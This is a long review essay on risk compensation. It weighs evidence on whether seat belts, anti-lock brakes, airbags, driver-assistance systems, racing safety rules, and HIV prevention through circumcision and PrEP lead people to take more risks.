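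*The Costs of Avoiding Accidents*, by Benedettini and Nicita, found a larger effect on non-occupants in Italy after the country introduced penalty points for driving offences. Belt offences fell by 68%. Each 1% fall in belt offences was associated with 0.13% fewer deaths and injuries among occupants and 0.18% more among non-occupants. The paper gives two possible reasons. Drivers may have felt safer, and they may also have treated penalty points as a budget. Driving without a belt and moderate speeding each carried five points, so a driver who buckled up could risk being caught speeding one more time. The second mechanism would increase speeding even if belts gave no protection, so the Italian figures cannot measure risk compensation alone.

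In *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking*, Lund and Zador (1984) directly studied driver behaviour in Newfoundland before and after a law that raised belt use from 16% to 77%. They concluded that riskier driving had not reduced the law's benefits. Because about 60 of every 100 drivers were newly belted, a large shift towards riskier driving should have been much easier to see than in an American state where use rose by 11 points. The study could still have missed small changes, or changes that took years to develop.

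### Experiments on individual drivers

An experimenter can tell people when to buckle up, so their own reasons for wearing a belt don't affect the results. For his dissertation, *Driving Safety and Safety Engineering* (later published with his supervisor, Scott Geller), Streff (1986) randomly assigned 56 psychology students to four groups. The students drove a five-horsepower go-kart round a clay oval for two sets of 15 laps. One group wore a harness throughout, and another never wore it. The third group put it on between the sets, and the fourth took it off.

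Belted and unbelted students drove equally fast in the first set of laps. Every group drove faster in the second, but the students who had just put the harness on sped up more than those who had worn it all along. Streff concluded that people compensate when they can compare being belted with being unbelted. However, the students who took the harness off reported feeling less safe but still cut their lap times by about 7%, as much as those who had never worn it.

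His evidence for compensation is weak. The group that later buckled up had been the slowest in the first set, so it had the most room to get faster, and by the second set its times did not clearly differ from the others'. The setting may also have encouraged speed. Two-thirds of the students said they drove fast because it was fun or exciting, and a strong fence surrounded the track.

Janssen, in *Seat Belt Wearing and Driving Behaviour* (1994), studied whether wearing a belt changed how people drove on Dutch motorways, because the country's belt law had reduced deaths less than expected. Habitual wearers and non-wearers drove an instrumented car for about 105 km, and the non-wearers drove the route twice, once with a belt and once without. They also changed lanes at speed and braked in front of an obstacle on a closed road. Janssen had wanted the habitual wearers to drive unbelted too, but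 most refused.

*Beslissingsprocessen van verkeersdeelnemers* (Levelt, 1992), a Dutch review of the experiments, reports that habitual wearers drove at a median speed of 108.3 km/h. Non-wearers were already faster without a belt, at 112.3 km/h, and reached 115.0 km/h with one. The belt therefore raised their median speed by 2.7 km/h, but their mean speed by only 1.2 km/h. The two groups differed on 21 of 39 measures of driving, while putting on a belt changed 10 of the 39.

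In a related laboratory task, Janssen assumed that the chance of an accident rises with the third power of speed and its severity with the second. On that assumption, the extra speed would increase expected harm by 6% to 13%. If a belt cuts the risk of death by 45%, the extra speed would cancel 7% to 15% of that benefit. This rough estimate accounts only for changes in speed.

Some of the non-wearers then promised to wear belts for a year and returned for three more sessions. The share of their following gaps that were shorter than half a second rose from 5.5% to 13.4%, while in the control group it reached 6.7%. Their extra speed, however, had disappeared by the last session. Levelt notes that the groups were small and that the control drivers' behaviour varied widely. He agrees with Janssen that nobody can reliably estimate an effect on accidents from these results. The results also concern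 people who had resisted wearing belts, and they may respond differently from other drivers.

Compensation was complete in Janssen's laboratory task, where participants used a computer to choose a driving speed for an imaginary month. Slow driving cost them money in lost time, and fast driving made a costly accident more likely. When Janssen told them that the chance of an accident had halved, they returned almost immediately to their old level of risk. Participants who were not told took about 200 rounds to do the same. This resembles Wilde's risk homeostasis, but Levelt points out that people who wanted only to earn the most money would have chosen nearly the same speeds.

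### What crash data can measure

In May 2026, Maheshri and Winston challenged much of the research on belts. Their main objection is that crash tests and police reports cannot show whether belts change the number of crashes. If belts halve the risk of dying in a crash but lead to 20% more crashes, deaths fall by 40%, but a researcher with data only on crashes will still report a 50% reduction.

They also object that the drivers in police files probably differ in skill and temperament from those who avoid crashing. Even Leonard Evans's comparison of belted and unbelted people in the same car, which yielded an estimated 42% reduction in deaths, covers only people who travel with someone whose belt habits differ from their own. Maheshri and Winston also distrust studies that put cameras in cars, since volunteers may drive differently when they know someone is watching.

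They even reject the argument that crash data are still useful for engineering. Their reason is that a car that protects better in the laboratory might encourage enough risk-taking to increase deaths. That is possible, but researchers still need crash data to estimate the direct effect. The critique shows only that they should not treat that estimate as the number of lives a law will save.

The critique is strongest against studies such as *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited* (Traynor, 1993), which used individual accident reports and found that drivers became more aggressive and less attentive in safer conditions. Those reports omit drivers who compensated without crashing. The objection to artificial settings also applies to the go-kart and computer-task experiments, and partly to Janssen's motorway drives, where the danger was real but the volunteers knew he was recording them.

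Maheshri and Winston accept the studies of state laws, including those by Cohen and Einav and by Anderson and colleagues, because state death rates reflect the behaviour of all drivers. Their critique therefore does not apply to the fall in occupants' deaths, the mostly null results for non-occupants, or the exceptions to those null results. For the same reason, it does not apply to the increase that Evans and Graham found. It also does not apply to the observations in Newfoundland, which did not depend on crashes.

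### Why belt laws save fewer lives than expected

Crash-based estimates measure what happens when a person starts wearing a belt, while state-level estimates, mostly 4% to 9%, measure what happens when a state passes a belt law, which does not change most people's habits. This counts against Maheshri and Winston's argument that differences in context cannot explain the gap between the two kinds of estimate. In *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness* (1991), a chapter of his book, Leonard Evans points out that the reduction in a population equals the effect of wearing a belt only if everyone wears one.

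If a belt cuts the risk of death by 45% and a primary law raises wearing from 30% to 52%, occupants' deaths should fall by about 11%, assuming that nobody drives differently and that wearers and non-wearers crash equally often. Anderson and colleagues found a fall of 5% to 9%. Most of the apparent gap between the 45% and their estimate therefore comes from comparing different quantities, leaving a shortfall of 2 to 6 percentage points. If compensation caused all of that shortfall, the offset share would be about 20% to 55%.

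Selective wearing, in which cautious drivers obey the law and reckless ones do not, could produce the same shortfall. If the 48% who still refuse to wear a belt have twice as many serious crashes as everyone else, the same law would cut deaths by only 7%, even if nobody drove differently.

There is good evidence that belt wearers are more cautious drivers. In Janssen's study, habitual wearers drove more slowly, and *Seat Belt Usage and Risk Taking in Driving Behavior* (1980) reported that unbelted drivers on a Detroit freeway followed other cars more closely. Virginia Tech's *If you think seatbelt use inconvenient, consider the inconvenience of being injured* (2013) described an analysis of 100 instrumented cars, which found that occasional users were more likely to wear belts on high-speed roads. A law may therefore increase belt wearing mainly on slower trips, where a crash is less likely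 to be fatal.

If reckless drivers are the last to buckle up, however, each additional percentage point of belt use should save more lives as use approaches 100%. Cohen and Einav looked for this pattern and did not find it. Maheshri and Winston add that belt use rose from about 70% to 92% between 2000 and 2023, while road deaths fell by only about 2%. They acknowledge that this comparison does not control for other changes, and many drivers acquired smartphones during those years.

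Measurement may explain some of the shortfall too. The roadside surveys were done in daylight, usually midweek, so they could miss people who leave their belts off at night. Cohen and Einav say their estimate differs from the official one because the government used belt-wearing figures for drivers in fatal crashes, which differ from roadside counts. The shortfall could also be due to chance, since the 9% estimate has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, which easily includes the expected 11%.

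The offset share for belt laws is probably well below half and may be close to zero. Selective wearing and imprecise data could account for the whole shortfall, and the main estimates show no rise in non-occupants' deaths. Compensation is still possible, and the increases among non-occupants in some other estimates are a reason to take it seriously.

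## Anti-lock brakes, airbags, driver assistance and motor racing

Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels from locking during hard braking, so the driver can still steer and usually stops sooner on a wet road. Drivers can feel them working, whereas an airbag does nothing until a crash. If people compensate mainly for protection they notice, anti-lock brakes should change driving more than airbags do.

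The two devices also need different tests for risk compensation. An airbag can't prevent a collision, so if drivers have more collisions after getting an airbag, they are probably driving less carefully. Anti-lock brakes are meant to prevent collisions, so a crash count mixes their direct effect with any change in behaviour. Researchers have to watch the driving itself to separate the two.

### The taxi experiments

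In the early 1980s few German cars had anti-lock brakes, although the brakes had done well in tests. Aschenbrenner and Biehl, in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, tested a prediction of Wilde's risk homeostasis theory that the brakes would not reduce accidents in the long run. They randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to taxis with or without the brakes, which removed self-selection. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

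The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than those without, according to Vrolix, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and got into more situations in which someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. They also braked extremely hard more often, though this is weaker evidence of risk-taking, because anti-lock brakes make harder braking possible. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how well the brakes worked in certain conditions.

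As an estimate of the direct effect, Leonard Evans, in the chapter reproduced by Science Serving Society, cites a forecast that fitting anti-lock brakes to every German car would cut severe crashes by 10% to 15%. If the brakes actually had no effect on the number of accidents, the offset share was about 100%. Evans thought they had still reduced harm, because the extra crashes seemed to be less severe than the ones prevented. However, Vrolix reports that another year of the company's records showed no difference in severity either, and that the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads. One taxi company probably had too few accidents to distinguish a 10% benefit from none, so the changes in driving are better evidence that drivers compensated than the accident count is that they cancelled the whole benefit.

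Sagberg and colleagues (1997), in *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, filmed traffic on the way to Oslo airport and matched 213 taxis to questionnaires that the drivers filled in on arrival. The drivers did not know that anyone was measuring their driving. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead by 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 seconds for the others, which is about 13 metres closer at 80 km/h.

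The brakes made no difference to speed, possibly because traffic was too dense for drivers to choose their own speed. Drivers with anti-lock brakes also wore seat belts less often, but this could be due to differences in the drivers' backgrounds or in other features of their cars. The differences in following distance could have the same causes, since the taxis were not randomly assigned. Sagberg and colleagues concluded that drivers compensate more for devices that prevent accidents than for devices that reduce injuries.

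### Drivers who did not seem to change

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration studied the question because anti-lock brakes had not reduced crashes as expected. Its analyst Kahane had found that cars with the brakes had 24% fewer fatal multi-vehicle crashes on wet roads, but 28% more fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road. The increase is consistent with drivers taking bends too fast.

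Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, measured the speeds of cars on Ohio roads with a laser gun and used number plates to identify those with anti-lock brakes. These cars were slightly faster on average at each site, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers did not measure following distance, where the Norwegian effect had appeared.

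A second experiment did measure it, in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2002). The researchers lent instrumented cars to 12 commuters for two months each, and disabled the anti-lock system for one of those months by removing a fuse. They found no significant difference in speed, following distance, acceleration or lane changes between the two months. Younger and older drivers did differ, which the researchers treated as a check that their method could detect real effects. But a sample of 12 can reveal only fairly large differences, and the gap between age groups may be much larger than any response to anti-lock brakes.

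Commuters who seldom braked hard may also not have noticed the change in their brakes. The researchers had recruited them for a study of "normal driving" without mentioning brakes, and hid every sign of the anti-lock system during the month without it. Mazzae and colleagues describe an earlier test-track experiment by Smiley and Rochford in which drivers heard about the benefits of anti-lock brakes and half of them practised emergency stops. Those who had practised with anti-lock brakes drove faster.

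Many ordinary drivers know much less about anti-lock brakes. In the agency's telephone survey, 18% did not know whether their car had them, and many did not know what they did. Mazzae and colleagues reasonably asked how people could adapt to something they barely understood. Taxi drivers spend all day in their cars and would soon learn how the brakes behave on a wet road, which may be why the taxi studies found a response and the American ones did not. But the 2001 report's conclusion that drivers do not adapt to the brakes in real traffic was too strong.

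Drivers' poor understanding of anti-lock brakes can also reduce the brakes' direct effect on safety. Some drivers in the survey misread the feedback through the pedal and might have lifted their foot at the wrong moment. When researchers suddenly pushed a foam car into drivers' path on a dry test track, only 32% braked hard enough to activate the system. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found that women with anti-lock brakes reported more accidents than women without them, but that accidents fell as drivers' knowledge of the system improved. If ordinary drivers benefit little from the brakes, a disappointing crash record does not show that riskier driving cancelled out a large benefit.

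Some of the extra crashes have a mechanical explanation. Vrolix describes a study by Evans and Gerrish, who found that anti-lock brakes cut the risk of running into the car ahead by 32% on wet roads, but raised the risk of being hit from behind by 30%. A car that stops sooner is more likely to be hit by a following car with worse brakes. This offsets much of the benefit even if the car's owner drives no differently. On dry roads, drivers with anti-lock brakes were 23% more likely to hit a moving car ahead, which suggests that they followed more closely or drove faster. However, that estimate has a standard error of 15 percentage points, so chance could easily explain it.

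Run-off-road crashes are harder to explain. One theory was that panicking drivers turned the wheel too far, which makes little difference when the front wheels are locked but can send a car with anti-lock brakes off the road. In the agency's tests, drivers often steered too far, but few cars left the road as a result. A 2000 analysis that included newer cars found that anti-lock brakes seemed to prevent run-off-road crashes, although rollovers of light trucks and vans remained a problem. This improvement is evidence against risk compensation as the main cause, because compensation should not disappear as drivers get used to a device. But the analysis also included cars whose owners had chosen the brakes as an option, and those owners may have been more careful.

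### Airbags and the drivers who chose them

Early evidence on airbags came from insurance claims. Hoffer and Millner, whose 1992 study Vrolix reviews, followed 21 car models in which a driver's airbag had become standard. Compared with other cars, injury claims rose for 16 of the models and collision claims rose for 18. The rise in collision claims is more striking, because airbags do not cause or prevent collisions. A later study with more data compared four periods. In two of them it found more injury claims after airbags arrived, and in the other two it found no effect. Critics also asked whether rental cars in the data had produced the increase.

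Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 individual drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, because claims for a car model do not show who switched to it. During those years, 271 of the drivers moved to a car with an airbag and 270 to a car with anti-lock brakes. The researchers chose about half the sample from drivers who had been in an accident, then weighted the results to match the state's mix of accidents.

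Winston and colleagues tried to account for self-selection by jointly estimating drivers' choice of each device and their chance of an accident, allowing for unmeasured traits that affected both. Their two instruments were insurers' discounts for the devices and whether the driver had owned another car with the same device. Previous ownership is a doubtful instrument, because a cautious person might buy airbags twice and have fewer accidents.

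In a 2006 study, Clifford Winston, Vikram Maheshri and Fred Mannering found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to acquire airbags and anti-lock brakes, but that neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. They concluded that drivers had used the extra protection to make faster trips.

The data are too sparse to support that conclusion. The sample contained 614 accidents with only property damage and just 16 with an evident injury or worse. An airbag reduced the chance of such an injury by an estimated 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 70% fall to a 30% rise. Winston and colleagues compare the 20% with an official prediction of up to 40%, which would mean an offset share of about half. But earlier in the paper they give the official prediction as 20% for injuries and up to 40% for deaths.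 If 20% is the right benchmark for injuries, the offset share is zero.

They acknowledge that they cannot reject a partial or even a complete offset, but they cannot reject the absence of one either. The collision estimate does not support their case, because drivers with airbags had fewer collisions, though this difference could also be due to chance. The study is useful evidence that cautious people buy safer cars, but weak evidence that they then drive less carefully.

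### Automatic braking and partial automation

Winston and colleagues expected drivers to respond the same way to the next generation of devices, and warned that they might react to collision-avoidance systems by following more closely, driving faster or paying less attention. Twenty years later, two of them studied the question again with much better data.

Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026), in *AI at the Wheel*, studied driver-assistance systems such as automatic emergency braking, lane-departure warnings, blind-spot protection and adaptive cruise control (which keeps a set distance from the car ahead). They linked every vehicle registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018 to the state's police accident reports, so the data include cars that never crashed.

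The researchers compared versions of the same model. For example, the most expensive version of the Acura MDX got driver assistance in the 2015 model year, the middle version got it in 2018, and the cheapest did not get it during the study. If accidents among the most expensive cars fell from 2015 relative to the other versions, driver assistance was the likely reason.

| Type of accident | Estimated change with driver assistance | Clearly different from zero? |
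|---|---|---|
| All single-vehicle accidents | −14% | Yes |
| All multi-vehicle accidents | −11% | Yes |
| Fatal single-vehicle accidents | −32% | Yes |
| Fatal multi-vehicle accidents | −1% | No (range −22% to +28%) |

These figures already include the effect of any riskier driving, so compensation did not cancel the benefit in the first three rows. The study did not estimate the direct effect, so the share of it that riskier driving offset is unknown. The study also did not measure speeding or attention. Owners did not drive clearly more or fewer miles.

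The benefit was smaller in the first model year with driver assistance than in later ones. Carmakers may have improved the systems, or drivers may have learned to use them better. If drivers also grew more complacent, the effect was not strong enough to reverse the trend.

Self-selection is still possible, since careful drivers might have switched to the expensive version when it gained driver assistance. However, data on more than 200,000 owners showed only small changes in who bought these versions. A carmaker could also have added other safety equipment to the same version in the same year, which would make driver assistance look more effective than it was.

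Insurance data also show a benefit. In a study of Mazdas from the 2015 to 2023 model years, described in IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), crash reductions grew as carmakers bundled more features together. Automatic emergency braking had some of the strongest results, according to Roads & Bridges' *Which Driver Assistance Features Are Actually Reducing Crashes?*, but repairs became more expensive because the sensors cost more to replace.

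Drivers may respond differently to different assistance features. iHLS's *Not All Driver Assistance Systems Improve Behavior Equally, Study Finds* reports on a study of driving data from nearly 200,000 vehicles sold in 2018 and 2019. The study examined blind-spot detection separately from warnings of lane departure or a collision ahead, and found that they affected driving habits differently. An average for a whole package of features can therefore hide riskier driving in response to one feature and safer driving in response to another.

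Haghani, Vij and colleagues (2025) report in *Driver assist technology saves lives* that one in five Australian motorists whose cars have driver assistance features has switched off at least one. This reduces the benefit of fitting them, but it is not risk compensation, since those drivers have given up the protection instead of taking more risks because of it.

Automatic emergency braking acts only when a crash seems likely, so drivers seldom experience it. Adaptive cruise control works continuously, as does partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Automotive Fleet draws this distinction and reports that emergency warning and intervention features have consistently reduced insurance claims. Continuous systems give drivers far more opportunity to learn that they can look away.

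Small experiments suggest that drivers are less careful when they use adaptive cruise control. Vrolix reviews a simulator study in which drivers with the system went faster and came closer to the car ahead. In another experiment, four of 12 drivers hit the car in front when the system failed. On a closed track, 18 drivers braked in time in response to the lead car's brake lights about a third less often with the system than without it. The effect was greatest among people who scored high on sensation-seeking.

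Attention can also decline with experience. Automotive Fleet's *Drivers Using Vehicle Safety Assistance Tech Lose Focus on the Road* (2020) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT in which 20 volunteers handled electronics and took both hands off the wheel more often as they came to trust the automation. Most partially automated cars now have safeguards against this, such as reminders to pay attention. But researchers still knew little about how these safeguards affect drivers over time, according to *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025), a month-long study of 14 new users of Tesla's Autopilot.

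Looking away is less dangerous while the system is controlling the car well, and much more so when a situation arises that it can't handle. The offset share therefore depends on how often the system fails as well as how inattentive drivers become. These experiments were too small to measure the effect of inattention on crashes. The Texas study can't isolate that effect either, because it estimated the combined effect of the features, and emergency braking could have prevented enough crashes to hide some harm from inattention.

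### Motor racing

Racing avoids several of these problems. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) notes that in NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, the cars are similar and the drivers are all highly skilled and seldom race in the rain. The organisers also make safety equipment compulsory, so careful drivers cannot choose safer cars than other drivers. Russell Sobel said in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) that he could see how the same drivers responded on the same tracks when their cars became safer.

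Sobel and Nesbit (2007) studied NASCAR races from 1972 to 1993 in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*. They found that drivers became more reckless as cars became safer, but were still less likely to be injured (The New Zealand Initiative, *Does society's suppression of risk actually increase risk-taking behaviour?*). The recklessness therefore offset only part of the safety gain for drivers.

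*Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) compared races before and after a major safety rule that protected drivers but not other people at the track. It found more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews after the rule. Like the non-occupant test for seat belts, this comparison looks at harm to people the safety measure does not protect. It does not estimate how much of the drivers' own safety gain was offset by riskier driving.

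In 2007, when NASCAR was introducing a safer design called the Car of Tomorrow, Nesbit predicted in Jayski's *Study* (2007) that crashes would settle at a higher rate even after drivers had got used to it. Andrew Maness later analysed 662 races from 1994 to 2013 and found, according to *Sex, Drugs and Economics* (2014), that the new car, a head and neck restraint and energy-absorbing track walls together led to 3.6% more wrecked vehicles. This fits Nesbit's prediction, but it does not show how much of the increase came from the car, or whether the car was simply harder to control.

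An increase of 3.6% would cancel only a small part of a large safety gain. The offset share would be about 14% if the three changes cut a driver's risk of injury in a wreck by 20%, and under 4% if they cut it by half. Maness also estimated that a 10% improvement in driver safety raises recklessness by as much as 3.8%. If wrecks rise by the same percentage as recklessness, this implies an offset share of at most about a third.

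Accounts from the sport at the time also fit a partial offset. According to a news report quoted by Econlib, nobody had died in NASCAR's top three series in five years, but the president of one racing team complained that drivers had become complacent and were making riskier moves. Racing deaths are rare enough that five years without one is weak evidence of greater safety, but racing could easily have become much safer even as driving got worse.

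The only estimate of a complete offset comes from Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimated that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, an offset share of about 100%. The estimated response was stronger when the analysis considered only changes in the chance that an accident would kill the driver. Few drivers compete in a season, so the number of casualties was small and the estimate is probably imprecise.

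Racing drivers have unusually strong reasons to compensate. Suppose a driver goes 2% faster because the car is safer. On a 50 km trip at 100 km/h, an ordinary driver saves about 35 seconds. Over a 500-mile race at 150 mph, a racing driver gains almost four minutes, enough for a lead of several laps. If one driver accepts more risk, rivals may have to do the same to keep up. Racing drivers also know exactly what equipment they have, and practise near the car's limits.

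Studies of racing can therefore show that skilled people take more risks when a crash becomes less dangerous, and self-selection confuses their results less than it does in most road studies. They can't show how much ordinary drivers compensate, because ordinary drivers gain far less from speed and often know little about the devices that protect them. Even in NASCAR, where the incentive to compensate is strong, drivers seem to have kept much of the added safety.

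## Randomised HIV prevention trials of circumcision and PrEP

Circumcision roughly halves a man's risk of catching HIV from a woman. Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a medicine that HIV-negative people take to prevent infection, can reduce the risk by much more if taken regularly. Neither gives complete protection, so health officials worried that people would use condoms less or have more partners. Researchers tested both methods in randomised trials, which remove the self-selection that weakens most studies of drivers.

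Men know whether they have been circumcised, so a circumcision trial can detect risk compensation. Its HIV result also includes the effect of any compensation, because men who took more risks after surgery would have caught HIV more often. Most PrEP trials were blinded, so only an open-label trial in which one group receives PrEP later can detect compensation and include its effect in the HIV result.

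### Three circumcision trials

In trials in South Africa, Kenya and Uganda between 2002 and 2006, researchers offered circumcision to half of the volunteers immediately and asked the rest to wait about two years. *Randomized, Controlled Intervention Trial of Male Circumcision for Reduction of HIV Infection* (Auvert, Taljaard and colleagues, 2005) reports the South African trial, at Orange Farm, near Johannesburg, and *Male circumcision for HIV prevention in young men in Kisumu, Kenya* (Bailey, Moses and colleagues, 2007) reports the Kenyan one. The counts for the Ugandan trial, in Rakai district, come from the review *Impact of male circumcision on risk of HIV infection in men*.

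| Trial | Men | New HIV infections, immediate circumcision | New HIV infections, waiting group | Reduction in HIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Farm | 3,128 | 20 | 49 | 60% |
| Kisumu | 2,784 | 22 | 47 | 53% |
| Rakai | 4,996 | 22 | 45 | About 50% |

All three trials stopped early because the benefit was clear. The figures probably understate the surgery's effect, since some men in each group did not keep to their assignment. When Auvert and colleagues classified the Orange Farm men by whether they were actually circumcised, the reduction was 76%.

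The Orange Farm trial also produced the clearest sign of risk compensation. Circumcised men reported an average of 5.9 sexual contacts in months 4 to 12, compared with 5.0 in the waiting group, and 7.5 compared with 6.4 in months 13 to 21. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The other four measures of sexual behaviour, including unprotected sex and the number of partners outside marriage, showed no statistically significant difference, although most were slightly higher among circumcised men.

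An increase of about 17% in sexual contacts would not cancel much of the benefit. If infections rise in proportion to contacts, the reduction in HIV would have been about 66% instead of 60% had circumcised men behaved like the others, which is an offset share of about 9%. Auvert and colleagues adjusted more fully for reported behaviour, and the reduction rose only from 60% to 61%, which implies an offset share of less than 2%. Both figures depend on what the men told interviewers.

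Bailey and colleagues reported no risk compensation in the Kisumu trial, but the detailed results are less clear. *Risk Compensation Is Not Associated with Male Circumcision in Kisumu, Kenya* (Mattson, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) summarises them. Both the circumcised men and those waiting for circumcision took fewer risks after joining the trial, but by 24 months the waiting group had reduced its risk-taking more. Circumcised men were more likely to report unprotected sex in the previous six months and less likely to report always using condoms. The share with two or more partners kept falling in the waiting group but levelled off after six months among circumcised men.

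Circumcised men could have compensated even if their risky behaviour fell, because the waiting group shows how they would probably have behaved without the surgery. If counselling made the waiting men more careful than the circumcised men, part of the surgery's benefit was lost. However, the statistical evidence for the two condom results was only moderate, and Bailey and colleagues did not adjust for testing several behaviours at several visits, so a few differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

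The Rakai results were mixed at six months. Equal shares of circumcised men and men still waiting for circumcision used condoms every time, but circumcised men were more likely to use them inconsistently and less likely not to use them at all. Waiting men were more likely to drink alcohol when they had sex. At 12 and 24 months, the groups had similar condom use and similar numbers of partners.

### A closer look at Kisumu

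Each trial had measured only a few behaviours, so Mattson and colleagues interviewed 1,319 of the Kisumu men in more detail. They asked about every sexual relationship in the previous six months, for up to 12 partners, and combined 18 behaviours into a single risk score. They also used laboratory tests for gonorrhoea, chlamydia and trichomoniasis, sexually transmitted infections (STIs) that circumcision was not thought to affect much. An increase in these infections would suggest riskier sex even if men misreported their behaviour.

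Risk scores fell similarly in both groups, and none of the 18 behaviours differed significantly between them at any visit. At the start, 28% of each group had recently had unprotected sex with more than one partner. After a year, the share had fallen to 14% among circumcised men and 12% among men awaiting circumcision.

At six months, 6% of circumcised men had a new STI, compared with 3% of men still waiting to be circumcised. This could reflect risk compensation, but the circumcised group also had more STIs when the trial began (10% compared with 7%), and untreated partners might have reinfected them. By 12 months the difference had disappeared.

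The study could have missed a small effect. Mattson and colleagues designed it to detect a difference of seven percentage points in the share of men having unprotected sex with two or more partners. At 12 months, 55% of circumcised men had at least one partner with whom they did not always use a condom, compared with 50% of men still waiting for circumcision, a gap that could be due to chance. Even if the gap was real and raised circumcised men's exposure to HIV in proportion, it would have offset only about 5% of a 60% reduction in HIV risk.

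### Beliefs about protection

Risk compensation theory predicts that men will take more risks after circumcision if they think it protects them. In the Kisumu interviews, 57% of the circumcised group and 56% of the waiting group believed at the start that circumcision was protective, and about three-quarters of each group believed it a year later. Orange Farm's results became public during that year, which may explain some of the change. Men who held the belief were no more likely than others to have sex or to have high risk scores.

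In *Is Sex Like Driving?*, Wilson, Xiong and Mattson (2011) used the Kisumu experiment to study the role of belief more directly, comparing the effect of circumcision on men who already thought it was protective with its effect on men who did not. Only the first group had reason to feel safer from HIV after surgery, yet feeling safer appeared to make them take fewer risks.

Wilson and colleagues suggest that circumcision made men less fatalistic. If a man thinks that each unprotected act with an infected partner carries a 50% chance of infection, then after five such acts he would put his chance of already having HIV at 97%, and a sixth would add less than two percentage points. If he learns that the risk per act is only 25%, he would put his chance of having HIV after five acts at 76%, and a sixth would add about six points. Halving the perceived risk per act makes the sixth act add almost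 four times as much to his perceived chance of having HIV, because he now thinks he is more likely to be uninfected and so has more to lose.

They also found an apparent competing effect that does not depend on believing in the protection. Xiong's (2011) undergraduate thesis on the same experiment, *The Behavioral Response to Male Circumcision*, reported that circumcision increased risky behaviour, but with no net change among men who believed it was protective. If so, the men who took more risks were those with the least reason to feel safe, so perceived safety would not explain their extra risk-taking, although it would still offset some of the benefit of circumcision.

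These conclusions are less secure than the main trial results because the researchers randomised circumcision but not men's beliefs about it. Men who had heard that circumcision prevents HIV may also have been better educated or more interested in their health, and either could have affected how they responded to the surgery.

An experiment in Malawi avoided this problem by assigning the information at random. For *Responding to Risk* (2014), Godlonton, Munthali and Thornton surveyed men aged 25 to 40 in 69 villages in 2008. In half the villages, interviewers spent about ten minutes explaining that three trials had found that circumcision partly protects against HIV. A year later, the researchers asked about 900 circumcised and 300 uncircumcised men about their sexual behaviour. The information should have made circumcised men feel safer and uncircumcised men feel more at risk.

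Uncircumcised men who heard the information reported about two fewer sex acts (26%) in the past month than those who did not, and used about one more condom. Circumcised men did not change their behaviour, with an estimated increase of 0.008 standard deviations on an index combining nine measures of risky sex. The study had a good chance of detecting an increase of 0.10, so it provides fairly strong evidence against a large response.

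However, the men's beliefs do not fully fit this explanation. Before the experiment, the typical man thought that one unprotected act with an infected woman was certain to transmit HIV, whether or not the man was circumcised. The true chance is below 1%. Because most men already put the risk for uncircumcised men at the maximum, the information could only lower the risk they perceived for circumcised men. Circumcised men revised their beliefs but did not change their behaviour. Uncircumcised men reported the large change in behaviour, but Godlonton and colleagues detected no clear change in their beliefs. The result for circumcised men is still useful evidence against compensation, but it is harder to say why uncircumcised men became more careful.

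### What the blinded PrEP trials add

iPrEx, the largest PrEP trial among men who have sex with men, enrolled 2,499 people in six countries, including a small number of transgender women. Participants were assigned a daily pill containing either two HIV drugs or a placebo. Those assigned the drugs caught HIV less often, even though blood tests detected the drugs in only about half of them. Another analysis used drug levels to estimate that daily use cuts the risk by 96% to 99%.

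During the trial, both groups reported fewer partners and more condom use. Regular counselling probably helped, although participants may also have told interviewers what they thought the counsellors wanted to hear. Because the trial was blinded, the lack of a difference between the groups is almost no evidence for or against risk compensation.

The iPrEx researchers therefore also asked participants which pill they thought they were taking. They found no evidence that participants who believed they had the drug took more risks as a result. This comparison is more informative because it separates people who felt protected from those who did not. One likely bias would also have exaggerated compensation. A man who took many risks and stayed HIV-negative might conclude that he was on the real drug, and his belief would then appear to have caused his risk-taking.

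But a guess is much weaker than knowledge. A participant who thought he had a 50% chance of taking the real drug, and that the drug had a 50% chance of working, would put his chance of being protected at 25%. People's guesses may also depend on side effects or general optimism, so a comparison based on them is not randomised.

The same problem affects most of the evidence in *Oral pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) to prevent HIV* (O Murchu, Marshall and colleagues, 2022), a review of 15 randomised trials with about 25,000 participants. The trials defined sexual behaviour so differently that the reviewers could not combine the results into one estimate. The review found no consistent difference between groups in condom use or number of partners. Over time, condom use stayed the same in four trials and rose in four others. The number of partners did not change in six trials, fell slightly in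 four and rose in one. No trial reported an increase in STIs.

The 15 trials are weaker evidence against risk compensation than they appear, because 12 compared PrEP mainly with a placebo and two others compared different drugs or dosing schedules. O Murchu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but point out that placebo trials can still show how people respond to the counselling and condoms that everyone receives.

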